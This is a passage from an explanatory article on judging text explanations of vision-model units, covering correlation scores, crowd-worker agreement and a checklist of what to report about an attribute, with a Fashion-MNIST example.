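Even the best average correlation, about 0.2, is low. A correlation of 0.2 means that a straight-line prediction based on whether an image fits the description accounts for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in the unit's activation. Part of the reason is that each explanation was limited to one concept. In a separate automated evaluation, allowing several concepts raised the score of Linear Explanations from 0.24 to 0.38 on ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 on ViT-B-16.

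The units may also be hard to describe in any words. Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scoring a text explanation makes it hard to separate the explanation's quality from the unit's interpretability. Studies that use example images instead of text avoid this problem. The ResNet-50 units were often active and tended to have several meanings. One responded to both trains and invertebrates. By contrast, a few descriptions of ViT-B-16 units had correlations above 0.5, including one for a unit that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

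For this reason, the researchers think methods based on language models might do better on sparse autoencoder units, which more often have a single meaning that the top images can reveal. Training also encourages FLINT's attributes to be selective, so the results for ordinary neurons in late layers don't settle how best to describe those attributes.

The researchers also warn that crowd workers are not experts. Pooling the workers' answers can correct for carelessness but not for missing knowledge, so the study may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise, such as knowledge of bird species. Agreement among the workers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When three of the researchers labelled images for the ten units in their trial, their kappa was 0.77. For Fashion-MNIST, a few careful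 people who agree beforehand on what counts as a long sleeve would probably do better than a crowd.

### What to report about an attribute

Readers can judge a description much more easily if the researcher states the following:

- The probe set, including its size, whether it contains training or held-out images, and whether the samples come from one class or from all of them.
- The ranking rule, such as activation or contribution to a class, along with the method of reducing a map to one number and of removing near-duplicates, where these apply.
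- The number of samples, with the activation and overall rank of each.
- A comparison with the same number of random images from the same class.
- A score over all images, preferably the correlation together with recall and precision, as well as the threshold for "active", the number of labelled images and the way they were sampled.

The samples for the invented attribute are the three pullovers with the highest activation among the 6,000 pullovers in the training set. Three random pullovers also have long sleeves. Over the 10,000 test images, the explanation "long-sleeved upper garment" has a recall of 99.5%, a precision of 79.6% and a correlation of 0.86. The explanation "wide outline" has the same correlation, and nobody has yet tested the two on a contrast set.
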